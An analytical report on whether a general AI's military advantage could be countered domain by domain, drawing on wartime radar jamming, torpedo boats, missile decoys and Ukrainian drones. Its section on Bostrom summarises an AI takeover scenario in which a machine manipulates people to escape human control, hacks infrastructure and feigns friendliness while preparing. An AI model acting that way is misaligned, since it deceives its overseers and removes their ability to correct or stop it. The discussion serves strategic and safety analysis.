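# Whether a general AI can be countered one military domain at a time

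## The argument from generality and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, and a few think it already has, but strategists are debating how it would affect the balance of power between states. Part of the debate concerns countermeasures, which are devices, tactics and postures that take away much of the value of an opponent's capability. In the past, a new weapon usually lost much of its advantage once opponents found a countermeasure, which often cost less than the weapon. Some writers argue that AGI would be different because it would improve many kinds of military activity at once and find a way around each countermeasure as it appeared. They conclude that a state without AI of similar quality could not defend itself for long.

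The argument depends largely on what "general" means. Narrow AI is built for one job, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images. In a May 2025 interview, Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, contrasted narrow AI with generative AI, the kind behind current chatbots, which he described as "a form of pure cognition" with a range of uses. He called generative AI a general-purpose technology, a term for technologies such as electricity that improve many activities and spread throughout an economy.

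Superintelligence goes beyond AGI to mean an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that this is a definition. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder and warns against a style of debate he names after Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If one side can assume that the AI has any power physics allows, that side can dismiss every proposed countermeasure. The argument is therefore worth discussing only for a system with some limits, one that reasons extremely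 well but cannot, for example, predict a private coin toss that a general uses to choose his line of attack.

In this report, a domain is a field of military activity, such as cyber operations, intelligence, logistics or weapons design. Armed forces also use the word for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Most countermeasures are piecemeal, meaning that they work against one capability in one domain and have no effect on the others. Jamming a drone's radio link, for example, does not stop a hacker from tampering with railway timetables. A general countermeasure works whichever domain the opponent's advantage lies in. The usual example is the threat of nuclear retaliation.

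### The premises and the conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Past military advantages eroded because opponents could counter each of them in its own domain, by cheaper means.
2. A general AI improves many domains together.
3. The same AI speeds up the search for an answer to each countermeasure.
4. Therefore a rival without comparable AI cannot keep up, and the historical pattern is no guide.

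"Comparable AI" means AI close enough to the leader's that the remaining gap does not decide the contest in question.

Strategic theorists have long made the claim about the past. According to Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace*, the strategist Edward Luttwak holds that a new technology gives an advantage only for a short time. Opponents find its weak points, its users respond with counter-countermeasures, and the contest continues. Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of Luttwak, adds that combatants look for cheap, narrowly specialised ways to defeat expensive, general-purpose forces. A specialised device can be cheap because it only has to exploit one weakness. Analysts compare the two sides' costs with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other side's spending.

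The review in Reason lists that search among the cases in which "linear logic fails", because an active opponent reacts. A cheap specialised weapon is therefore not a final answer either, because the owner of the expensive force can look for a way round it, and a device that exploits a single weakness loses its value once that weakness is gone. Believers in AGI can build on this argument, since they expect the AI to shorten the search. Finding a large warship's weakness doesn't change the ship, but a general AI could help to design its replacement.

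The clearest argument that many domains improve together comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that AI affects security by changing a few functions that nearly everything else depends on: scientific progress, situational awareness, planning, forecasting and the efficient use of resources. They also observe that the most advanced models have tended to get better at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the group that first passes one capability threshold will be the first to pass many. This is evidence about what models can do, not about how armies would perform. They also allow for "spiky" AI, with extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity and much less elsewhere.

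Writers who expect a broad advance predict many different capabilities, each of which would require a different countermeasure. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a system that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command and control, and that might also speed up science and industrial production. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects similar predictions from other authors, including coordinated drone swarms, new biological weapons, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

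Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment about submarines to illustrate how quickly the leader could overtake those countermeasures. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the United States would not yet have sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines on its first deployment. Any countermeasure developed through an ordinary procurement cycle would face sensors far more advanced than its designers had planned for.

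Even if one grants all this, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the argument makes two further assumptions. The first is that the rival has only piecemeal countermeasures, since a general one would spare it from answering each capability separately. The second is that the leader can field new designs, which means getting them tested, produced, staffed and into use by forces, about as quickly as its AI produces them. Fearon points out that turning a brilliant idea for a drone swarm into a working one takes factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions. In the submarine example, faster science helps the leader only once somebody has built the sensors and put them in the sea.

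### Breadth and speed

The argument contains two claims that people often treat as one. The breadth claim is that there would be too many new capabilities to counter at once. The speed claim is that the leader would make each counter obsolete soon after it appeared. Either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose that one country, Arden, has an advanced AI and another, Belmar, does not. Arden would have breadth without speed if its AI produced ten new military capabilities in a single year and then nothing new for a decade. Belmar knows how to counter all ten, but each counter costs $3 billion and it has only $12 billion to spend, so it closes four gaps and Arden attacks through the other six. Arden would have speed without breadth if its AI were good only at guiding drones. Belmar needs twelve months to field a new jammer and the AI needs one month to find a way round it, so Belmar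 has working protection against the drones for one month in every thirteen, while its other defences remain as good as before.

Belmar has a different way out in each story. Faced with ten capabilities at once, it needs money or allies, and its position improves over time because each counter keeps working after Belmar has paid for it. Against the fast-adapting drones, more money helps little, because the next jammer will last no longer than the previous one. Belmar does better to stop trying to jam the drones and rely on something they cannot easily reach, such as deep shelters. Both responses fail only when the ten capabilities arrive together and each also adapts within a month. The strong form of the argument requires this combined case.

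The pace of adaptation is easy to confuse with how suddenly AI raises the leader's military capability. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if this gain came gradually, other states could develop their own systems and keep rough parity, whereas a sudden gain would deny them the time. Arden could have its one-month drone cycle even if AI progress were slow, and Belmar might then build a similar AI of its own.

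### How far behind the rival is

Much of the disagreement about countermeasures arises because writers assume rivals with different levels of AI capability. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that the size of the capability gap matters, and that reaching a given level a week early does not secure victory. In his view, a state whose AI always stays nearly as good as the leader's is unlikely to lose its standing as a power.

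A rival with **no advanced AI** has money, factories, soldiers, spies and perhaps nuclear weapons, but no AI that can do research or planning at the leader's level. This case is the cleanest test of the argument, because any countermeasure that works for such a state works without comparable AI. Fearon thinks many would work, at least for a state trying to preserve its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

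How much it matters to be some months behind depends on how fast the leader is moving. If science moves at ten times its old pace, as in the submarine example, a six-month delay equals five years of progress at the old rate. The gap might also grow. Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that once AI systems do most AI research themselves, even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. Delaney says the gap might instead shrink if progress is slow enough for the follower to keep close, or if the follower steals the leader's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. He adds that a thief with much less computing power might still be unable to compete with the same model. A state some months behind could also use its weaker AI to work on defence, which a state with no advanced AI cannot do.

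**Comparable AI.** When both sides have comparable AI, they search for counters with similar tools, and the contest of measure and countermeasure may well resume at a faster pace. For instance, Fearon expects that a leap in cyber attack would also bring a leap in the ability to find and shut out intruders, with no clear net effect if both sides had the technology. The argument from generality gives no basis for a prediction about this case.

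Whether a rival is comparable to the leader depends on the contest. AI may also turn out to be spiky, meaning much better at some tasks than others, so the same state could be the leader's equal in cyber operations and years behind in weapons design.

### What counts as a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The phrase comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Authors differ on whether the holder must also be able to win without heavy losses. In the doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, the leader can neutralise its opponents quickly and with little or no loss to itself. Delaney defines a decisive advantage as a negligible chance of failing against any adversary, and reserves "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead that also lets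 its holder succeed with almost no losses.

Delaney's distinction seems more useful for thinking about countermeasures, because a countermeasure can fail to prevent defeat and still make victory too damaging for the winner to want. The distinction also shows that the argument's conclusion is far from world domination. A state might fall permanently behind in every domain and still be able to destroy several of the leader's cities. Katzke and Futerman accordingly treat undermining nuclear deterrents as a separate condition for a decisive military advantage, alongside a very rapid leap in capability.

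The answer matters well before anyone has built such a system, because a state that expects to be left defenceless has a reason to act before its rival succeeds, by sabotage or even by war, while a state that trusts its countermeasures can wait. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind in AI. It would lose more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but attack becomes more tempting if they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage. They add that merely believing there is time to develop a response can be stabilising. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could start a war as readily as a correct one.

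### The main positions

Those who accept the argument think the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Amadori and colleagues call this family of views the dominance doctrine.

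Two replies recur. The first is that opponents will keep finding affordable answers to whatever the AI invents. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that war forces militaries to respond in ways that deny easy victories even to a perfect intelligence. The second reply relies on nuclear weapons and leaves open who would win in individual domains. Fearon, its best-known defender in this debate, accepts that a one-sided AI lead in cyber operations could greatly strengthen conventional forces in the short run, but he denies that it would make a nuclear-armed state safe to invade.

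Some writers reject the framing. Amadori and colleagues identify a replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over much human work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all the others, and an extinction doctrine, the view that humans will lose control of superintelligence. If the extinction doctrine is right, it hardly matters which state could have countered which, because no state would control the AI.

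The dominance camp and its critics disagree about whether AI's abilities rise together across military tasks, and how long a lead lasts before rivals catch up by copying or theft. They also disagree about how quickly forces can turn designs into equipment, and whether nuclear retaliation would remain a countermeasure that works in every domain. Even if the dominance camp is right about AI's abilities, its conclusion fails if the critics are right about either production speed or nuclear retaliation.

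## How advantages in a single domain were countered

The argument's first premise is that opponents eroded past advantages one domain at a time and at lower cost. Four cases give a fair test of it: German air-defence radar in the Second World War, the torpedo boat, defences against ballistic missiles, and the drones of the war in Ukraine. Opponents found some way to counter all four, but the countermeasures were not always cheap, and the people who devised them usually had the technology they were countering. This makes the lesson harder to apply to a state without advanced AI.

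### Foil strips against radar

By 1942 Germany was using radar to direct its night fighters against British bombers. Each sector of the defensive line was about 20 miles wide and had a long-range radar to detect approaching aircraft. A more precise radar called Würzburg then followed one bomber while a second Würzburg followed a German fighter, and a controller on the ground guided the fighter pilot until he could see the bomber. Some fighters also carried a small radar called Lichtenstein. In *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, Squadron Leader Rob O'Dell puts average British losses from June 1942 at about 5% of the aircraft on each raid. Royal Air Force (RAF) studies suggested that three months of losses at that rate would weaken a bomber force unacceptably.

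The British counter, codenamed Window, consisted of paper strips backed with aluminium foil. A metal strip half as long as a radar's wavelength resonates with the signal and returns a strong echo. Würzburg worked at 53.5 centimetres and Lichtenstein at 61, so strips of about 27 centimetres degraded both. In the early hours of 25 July 1943, bombers on their way to Hamburg released 92 million strips, producing as many echoes as a force of 11,000 aircraft. Controllers relied on following a single bomber and could no longer pick one out. The RAF lost 1.5% of the force, compared with 7.2% in a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier.

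British researchers had suggested the strips in 1937 and worked out a practical version in 1942, but according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the RAF delayed using them for fear that the German air force would copy them. Germany had thought of the same device and held back for the same reason. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, even banned research into a defence against it in case the secret leaked. The British used the strips only after they had modified their own radars to cope with them.

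Germany recovered quickly. Controllers began broadcasting a running commentary on the whole bomber stream instead of trying to follow single bombers, and the foil clouds helped to mark the stream's route. O'Dell credits fighters using this method with destroying 7% of the force that attacked the Peenemünde weapons site in mid-August, less than four weeks after Hamburg. By early 1944 most night fighters carried a new radar, SN-2, which used a frequency the existing strips did not affect. The RAF lost 9.5% of the bombers it sent to Leipzig in February and 11.9% of those it sent to Nuremberg at the end of March.

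Window still confused the Würzburg radars that aimed anti-aircraft guns. On a night in March 1944 when strong winds scattered the foil, radar-guided guns accounted for 50 of the 72 bombers lost. The British learned of the SN-2 radar by luck in July 1944, when an inexperienced German crew landed in Suffolk by mistake in an aircraft carrying it. The RAF already had longer strips, made for a deception operation on D-Day, and within days it was using them against the new radar.

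Between August 1944 and January 1945, RAF losses on the main night raids averaged only 1.3%. O'Dell attributes this mostly to electronic warfare, although Germany was also short of fuel and had lost its forward radar stations in France. His best evidence is a series of trials in June 1945, when experienced German operators in Denmark used their intact network against RAF bombers and could never tell a decoy raid from a genuine one. The trials were held in daylight and without fighters, so they can't show how many aircraft the defenders would have shot down.

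### Torpedo boats and destroyers

The self-propelled torpedo, invented in the 1860s, allowed a small, cheap boat to sink a battleship. By the 1870s navies were building fast steam boats to carry it, and in the Chilean civil war of 1891 torpedo craft sank an armoured warship. Britain first responded with a larger gunboat, but it was too slow to catch torpedo boats.

In April 1892 the Admiralty asked shipbuilders for a faster ship to counter torpedo boats. In January 1894, HMS *Havock* became the first "torpedo boat destroyer" to enter service. Torpedoes of the time had to be fired from close in, so a ship that could make nearly 27 knots and carried four quick-firing guns had a good chance of sinking a torpedo boat before it came within torpedo range. *Havock* also had three torpedo tubes, so it could do the torpedo boat's job as well. Navies gradually replaced the small boats with destroyers,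 but torpedoes remained in use on destroyers and submarines.

### Decoys against missile defence

A ballistic missile sends its warhead through space at several kilometres per second. From the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union worked on interceptors to destroy these warheads in flight, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had 64 interceptors around Moscow.

An attacker can respond to missile defenses by putting several warheads on each missile, as the United States did from 1970, or by releasing decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar may not be able to tell them apart. If an attacker launches ten missiles with one warhead each, and the defender fires two interceptors at every object, the defender needs 20 interceptors. If each missile also releases nine convincing balloons, the defender needs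 200.

Defenders responded by waiting until the warheads and balloons fell back into the atmosphere, where the air slows balloons much more than warheads. American engineers designed a very fast short-range interceptor, Sprint, for these last seconds of flight, and the Soviet Union later added a similar weapon around Moscow. But a short-range interceptor protects only a small area. The United States completed one site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. Missile defence stayed small partly because of countermeasures and partly because a 1972 treaty had already limited both sides to a token number of interceptors.

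### Drones in Ukraine

At the start of the full-scale war in 2022, Ukrainian drones helped destroy Russian armoured columns advancing along a handful of roads. The Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, a large drone that can stay up for many hours, was among the most successful. *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), a paper by the retired US Army officer Amos Fox for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes how electronic warfare and anti-aircraft defences then sidelined most of these large drones. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones took over much of the work. Their pilots steer by live video and usually crash the drone and its explosive charge into the target. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year for some 110 billion hryvnias, or roughly $600 each.

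A jammer defeats an ordinary FPV drone by transmitting noise on the frequencies that carry its video and commands. Drone makers switched frequencies, and jammer operators did the same. In 2024 Russian units began to field drones that unreel a hair-thin optical fibre behind them, and by 2025 both armies had them, often with 10 to 20 kilometres of fibre. Because commands and video travel along the fibre as light, there is no radio link to jam. The drawbacks are a heavier drone, a fixed maximum range and a line that can snag or break.

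Nets can stop both kinds of drone. Soldiers hang mesh over roads and gun positions so that a drone tangles its propellers or explodes before it reaches its target. Both armies covered stretches of supply road with nets during 2025, and some of Ukraine's mesh was old fishing net donated by other European countries. Pilots have adapted again by looking for gaps in the nets and places where vehicles leave the covered road.

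| Innovation and its effect | How the counter worked | Time to appear | Cost of the counter against what it cancelled | What the innovator did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Würzburg radar: guided German fighters, guns and searchlights to bombers at night | Foil strips produced thousands of false echoes | Nearly three years from the first production sets, partly by British choice | About 900 bundles of strips for each bomber saved on the first night | Tracked the whole bomber stream; fielded a radar on another frequency |
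| Torpedo boat: let a small vessel sink a battleship | A faster ship with guns sank the boat before it came within range | More than 15 years; 21 months from the Admiralty's request to the first ship | About £36,000 per destroyer, to protect battleships costing about £900,000 | Put torpedoes on destroyers and submarines |
| Missile defence: interceptors to destroy warheads in flight | Extra warheads and decoys multiplied the targets | Extra warheads by 1970, while the first defences were going up; British decoys in 1982 | About £1 billion for the British decoy programme, against 64 interceptors | Added short-range interceptors; accepted limits by treaty |
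| FPV drone: precise strikes on vehicles and soldiers | Jamming cut the radio link; nets stopped the drone itself | Months for jamming; net-covered roads spread in 2025 | Mesh and jammers, against drones at about $600 each and the vehicles they would hit | Changed frequencies, then switched to optical fibre |

### Whether the counter was cheaper

A cost-exchange ratio below one favours the side using the countermeasure. The ratio depends on whether one compares the cost of the countermeasure with that of the weapon it defeats or that of the target it protects.

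Britain built destroyers to protect its battleships from torpedo boats. The destroyer *Havock* and its sister ship cost about £36,000 each, while a new battleship cost around £900,000, so a destroyer that saved one battleship cost about 4% as much as the ship it saved. Destroyers compared much less well with the torpedo boats themselves. *Havock* displaced 275 tons at full load, more than twice as much as a typical torpedo boat, and probably cost more than any boat it was meant to chase. Destroyers were worth buying because of the battleships they protected, and a poorer navy without battleships would have had little reason to buy them for this purpose.

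HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched* reports that the RAF lost 12 of 791 aircraft on the first night over Hamburg, when it dropped the strips of paper and foil known as Window. At the previous year's loss rate of 7.2%, it would have lost about 57, so the strips may have saved 45 bombers. HistoryNet gives 2,200 strips to a bundle, which makes about 42,000 bundles, or a little over 900 for each bomber saved. Window was therefore worth using as long as 900 bundles cost less than a four-engined bomber and its crew. By the third raid, a few days later, losses had risen to 3.6%. With the same number of aircraft and strips, that would mean about 28 bombers saved, at roughly 1,500 bundles each. The strips were still cheap, but each bundle was saving fewer bombers. Both estimates are rough because the RAF had changed other things since 1942.

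These sums leave out the cost of finding out what to make. Before the British could use Window against the Lichtenstein radar, they had to discover that the radar existed. In 1942 the crew of a Wellington bomber carrying radio receivers joined a raid and recorded an unfamiliar signal that grew stronger until a German fighter attacked. The damaged Wellington came down in the sea off Dover. Britain also paid for research, trials, and changes to its own radars in case Germany retaliated with the same method.

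Developing a way past a missile defence could be enormously expensive. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and other improvements to help its submarine-launched missiles get past the Moscow defences. Its designers also reduced the number of warheads on each missile from three to two to make room. An extra decoy balloon costs very little, but developing one that a Soviet radar would mistake for a warhead took years. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, set a cost test for American missile defences "at the margin", which asked whether adding to the defence would cost less than the additional missiles or decoys needed to overcome it. Most decoys look cheap by that test, but a small state that also has to pay to develop the first one may not find them cheap.

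### Luttwak's argument

Edward Luttwak (2002) argues in *Strategy*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, that advantages wear off because success provokes the opponent. A company with a good product can usually do better still by selling more of it, but a victorious army that keeps repeating its formula eventually reaches what he calls the culminating point of success, because neutral countries become alarmed and the states it has beaten find allies.

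An army has a limited number of engineers, and it will assign them to counter whichever weapon is doing it the most damage. Alex Weisiger observes in an essay for Perry World House that any technology giving one side a significant advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. Less effective equipment attracts less attention, so it stays modestly useful for longer, according to Defense.info's account of Luttwak's view. In a passage from his book quoted in Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, Luttwak argues that armed forces should therefore pay for a variety of second-best equipment alongside the best, even though engineers will see no merit in it.

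He goes further and argues that a weapon can fail because it works too well. If an anti-tank weapon could not be countered, armies would stop using tanks, and the weapon would have no targets. This response requires no technical skill, but it does require another way of fighting, and giving up tanks is a real loss. In *Strategy*, a pair of lectures at Yale, Luttwak (1989) makes a related point about nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s the US Army planned to rely on them so heavily that it would have struggled to fight a serious war without them. Yet in Vietnam American soldiers fought rifles with rifles, because nuclear weapons were too destructive to use.

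None of this proves that a general AI would also be countered. In the book, Luttwak says that a course of action tends to turn into its opposite unless some outside change in the participants' circumstances outweighs the logic of strategy. Someone who expects superintelligence could argue that it would be such a change. Luttwak's account of surprise supports the same argument. In the 2002 talk, he defines surprise as the condition in which "the other guy is not reacting" and says that it suspends the ordinary difficulty of conflict. An AI that could defeat each countermeasure before the opponent had fielded the next would, in effect, make surprise permanent.

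Attila's army came closest to having a broad advantage among Luttwak's examples. The Huns had bows that could pierce armour, more agile cavalry than their enemies, and horses whose milk and blood fed the riders on long marches. Luttwak, who gives the example only a few sentences, says they were still defeated after pushing on into France. Their mistake was overreach, which a more cautious leader with the same advantages might have avoided.

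### When countermeasures arrive in time

In each successful case, the opponent could observe the target, understood how it worked, had enough time to adapt, and had the industrial base to produce a countermeasure. Radar can be detected because it transmits, and engineers can take apart the wreckage of a drone. Understanding the principle can be harder. The RAF had strips that could jam SN-2 before it knew that SN-2 existed, and in the meantime it lost hundreds of bombers. Some British countermeasures made matters worse during those months, including Monica, a radar that warned bomber crews of fighters behind them. German fighters carried a receiver that picked up Monica's signal, and British testers later detected the signal from up to 130 miles away.

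Production mattered just as much. Late in the war Germany introduced Jagdschloss, a radar that resisted jamming and gave controllers a view in every direction. One controller recalled a raid on which "kill followed kill", but Germany had too few sets to change the outcome.

Armenia had even less time. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan used drones and precision weapons to destroy Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, and the fighting was over in six weeks. Azerbaijan used the drones openly, publishing videos of the strikes during the war. CIGI attributes much of their success to Armenia's lack of suitable air defences and its poor tactics, including tightly packed formations moving along predictable routes. In Ukraine two years later, air defences and jamming drove similar drones from most of the battlefield. The advantage eroded, consistent with the first premise, but only after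 Armenia had lost the war.

### Whether the makers had the same technology

The states that produced the countermeasures usually had expertise in the technology they were countering. Foil strips are simple, but the British knew what length to cut them because they had their own radars and an enemy set to examine. Two firms that already built torpedo boats, Yarrow and Thornycroft, built the first destroyers. Russia and Ukraine both make drones in huge numbers, and each learns about the other's weaknesses partly from its own failures.

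There are exceptions, where a countermeasure can be developed without the technology it counters. A fisherman's net can be used against drones without any knowledge of how they work. Britain developed decoys to get past missile defences without having any such defences itself, although it did have advanced missiles and American help. In 1999 US intelligence agencies judged that countries such as North Korea could have simple balloon decoys ready by the time they flight-tested a long-range missile.

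These countermeasures differ in how closely they depend on the inner workings of the weapon. Strips cut for one wavelength fail when the radar moves to another, and a jammer is useless once the drone no longer uses radio. After each such change, the defender has to develop a new countermeasure. A net works however the pilot controls the drone, as long as the drone still has to fly through the space the net covers. Balloons fall in between, since they rely on both the lack of air in space and the limits of the defender's sensors. A state without comparable AI would do best with countermeasures like the net, which it can choose without knowing how the leader's newest system works. However, these protect only particular places, so people who have to drive on uncovered roads are still exposed.

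## The case that a general AI outruns countermeasures

Writers who expect a general AI to outrun countermeasures think new threats would come from many directions at once, and each would change before the defender had finished dealing with it. Germany had an easier problem in 1943, when foil strips confused its radar, because it knew which device was responsible and could assign engineers to counter it. The argument began as a philosophical one about machines escaping human control and took about ten years to become one about rivalry between states.

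### One skill as a route to others

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He expects humanity to be in the same position towards a machine far more intelligent than itself. One chapter deals with the skills such a machine would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to that chapter for an online reading group, lists six of them:

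- improving its own intelligence
- strategy, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else

Bostrom argues that an AI could start with a few narrow skills and use them to gain the rest of the six. An AI that was good at AI research, for example, could build social skills for itself. One that was good at hacking could steal the computers it needed for more research, and that research could produce something to sell.

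A countermeasure that blocks one of a general AI's skills may not block the goal that skill served. Suppose that Arden, the imaginary country with advanced AI, wants to stop Belmar's army from moving by rail, and that Belmar disconnects its railway signals from every outside network. Arden's AI can no longer hack the signals, but it can still search satellite photographs for the most important bridges, design a cheap drone to hit them, or identify a supplier of spare parts that Arden could quietly buy. Belmar has to think of all these routes and counter each one separately.

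Members of the reading group discussed a simpler case, an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it was collecting a large part of the world's wealth. One member thought the world would close the electronic markets and make people sign for shares in person. That would be drastic, like an army giving up tanks because it can't protect them, but it might well work against an AI that can only trade. Another member worried that the AI's owners would spend the money on other things, including research into a more general AI. By the time the markets closed, the owners' advantage might no longer depend on trading.

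Bostrom's argument differs from the later military one in two ways. He counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A state at war needs much less, because its AI only has to beat one rival. But in Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be friendly while it prepares, so nobody is working on countermeasures. A state building a superintelligence would probably have rivals watching it.

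The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, doubts that greater intelligence would necessarily bring greater power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their huge advantage over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase occurred before humans appeared and had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over the world.

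One member of the reading group suggested an answer. People 20,000 years ago had minds much like ours but very little of our power, and the difference comes from knowledge that later generations built up. An AI could start with that knowledge, which rescues Bostrom's conclusion. But if power comes from accumulated knowledge, an AI has to make new discoveries to go beyond what people know, and some of those take experiments.

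### From machine takeover to military advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to states in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He concedes that the United States and its allies do not strictly need to lead in every military technology. Losing the lead in stealth or hypersonic missiles matters, but it "can be outweighed by advantages in other areas". He thinks superintelligence would change this, because its owner would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working in every area at once. A country can offset a rival's better missiles with better submarines, but not if the AI that improved the missiles is also improving the rival's submarines.

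A state that can't cancel an opponent's advantage may still be able to offset it by being stronger elsewhere, a response that the history of countermeasures tends to leave out. Aschenbrenner's point covers this response too, because a general AI would threaten both canceling and offsetting. A state without such an AI could offset the advantage only by finding a field in which the AI was of little use.

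In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that superintelligence would be more than another weapon because it offers "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". On their view, a countermeasure to any one weapon leaves the source of new weapons untouched. Foil strips blinded the Würzburg radar but did not stop laboratories from developing its successors. They propose threatening the source instead, by making it known that rivals would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence.

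They also distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. That would take something like a "transparent ocean", in which submarines could no longer hide, or a missile defence that stopped an adversary from striking back. They compare the only nation with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

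Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to hold such a lead. In an October 2024 essay, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he urged a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this might bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In later writing he dwells more on the danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune on an essay published that January, says Amodei thinks powerful AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" may be the most serious national security threat in a century. The phrase summarizes the breadth claim well, because a country has chemists, planners and hackers, and a rival that could counter the chemists would still have to deal with the others.

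In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, which reshaped geopolitics, and to the industrial revolution, which reshaped every economic and social issue. He says that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says the picture that emerges is of AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of nation-states.

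The two comparisons support different parts of the argument. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power within a few years, but they are a single kind of weapon. The industrial revolution changed almost everything, but it took generations, which gave other countries time to copy it. The strong form of the argument requires AI to change as much as the industrial revolution did, at closer to the speed of nuclear weapons, and neither comparison is evidence that it will.

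### Defending six domains at once

None of these writers calculates how much harder it is to defend many domains than one, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose Arden's AI gives it a new capability in each of six domains, and Belmar has a countermeasure to each that holds with a probability of 0.9. If the countermeasures hold or fail independently, the chance that all six hold is 0.9^6, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that at least one fails. With 20 domains, the chance that every countermeasure holds falls to 12%. To have a 90% chance of holding all six domains, Belmar would need each countermeasure to hold with a probability of more than 0.98.

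Independence is a doubtful assumption, however, because one AI is behind all six attacks. If it is cleverer than Belmar's analysts believed, it is probably cleverer in every domain, and an upgrade will improve all the attacks at about the same time. Methods also carry over between domains. A new way of finding software flaws would threaten a radar, a jammer and a railway signalling system, since all run on software. Pruet and colleagues observe that leading models tend to improve at many tasks together, which is further evidence against independence.

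At the other extreme, failures are fully correlated, so the six countermeasures either all hold or all fail. The chance that all six hold is then 90%, which is much better for Belmar than the 53% it has when failures are independent. A single AI behind every attack can still make things worse, because it can make the countermeasures fail together. The average number of failures is 0.6 in both cases, but the chance of losing all six rises from one in a million to one in ten.

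Which situation is more dangerous depends on how many failures Belmar can survive:

| What Belmar needs in order to survive | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if failures are fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| All six countermeasures hold | 53% | 90% |
| At least five hold | 89% | 90% |
| At least four hold | 98% | 90% |
| At least one holds | More than 99.99% | 90% |

The familiar form of the breadth claim, that more fronts mean more chances of a gap, therefore works best if the threats are unrelated and a single gap is fatal. A failure of cyber defences that cut off the army's communications might be fatal, while a failure in logistics might only be a setback. If Belmar can survive a couple of failures, it has more to fear from correlated threats, because they may succeed together and leave it nothing to fall back on. The 53% figure assumes that the threats are unrelated, so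 a supporter of the argument can't use it and also stress that one mind is behind every attack.

Even with correlation, the supporter can make a different argument, about time. Suppose that Arden trains a new model every year, and that each model has a 10% chance of defeating everything Belmar has, regardless of what happened in earlier years. Belmar's chance of getting through six years is again 53%. A defender can therefore be fairly safe against this year's AI but much less safe over a long series of new ones.

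### A century of progress in a decade

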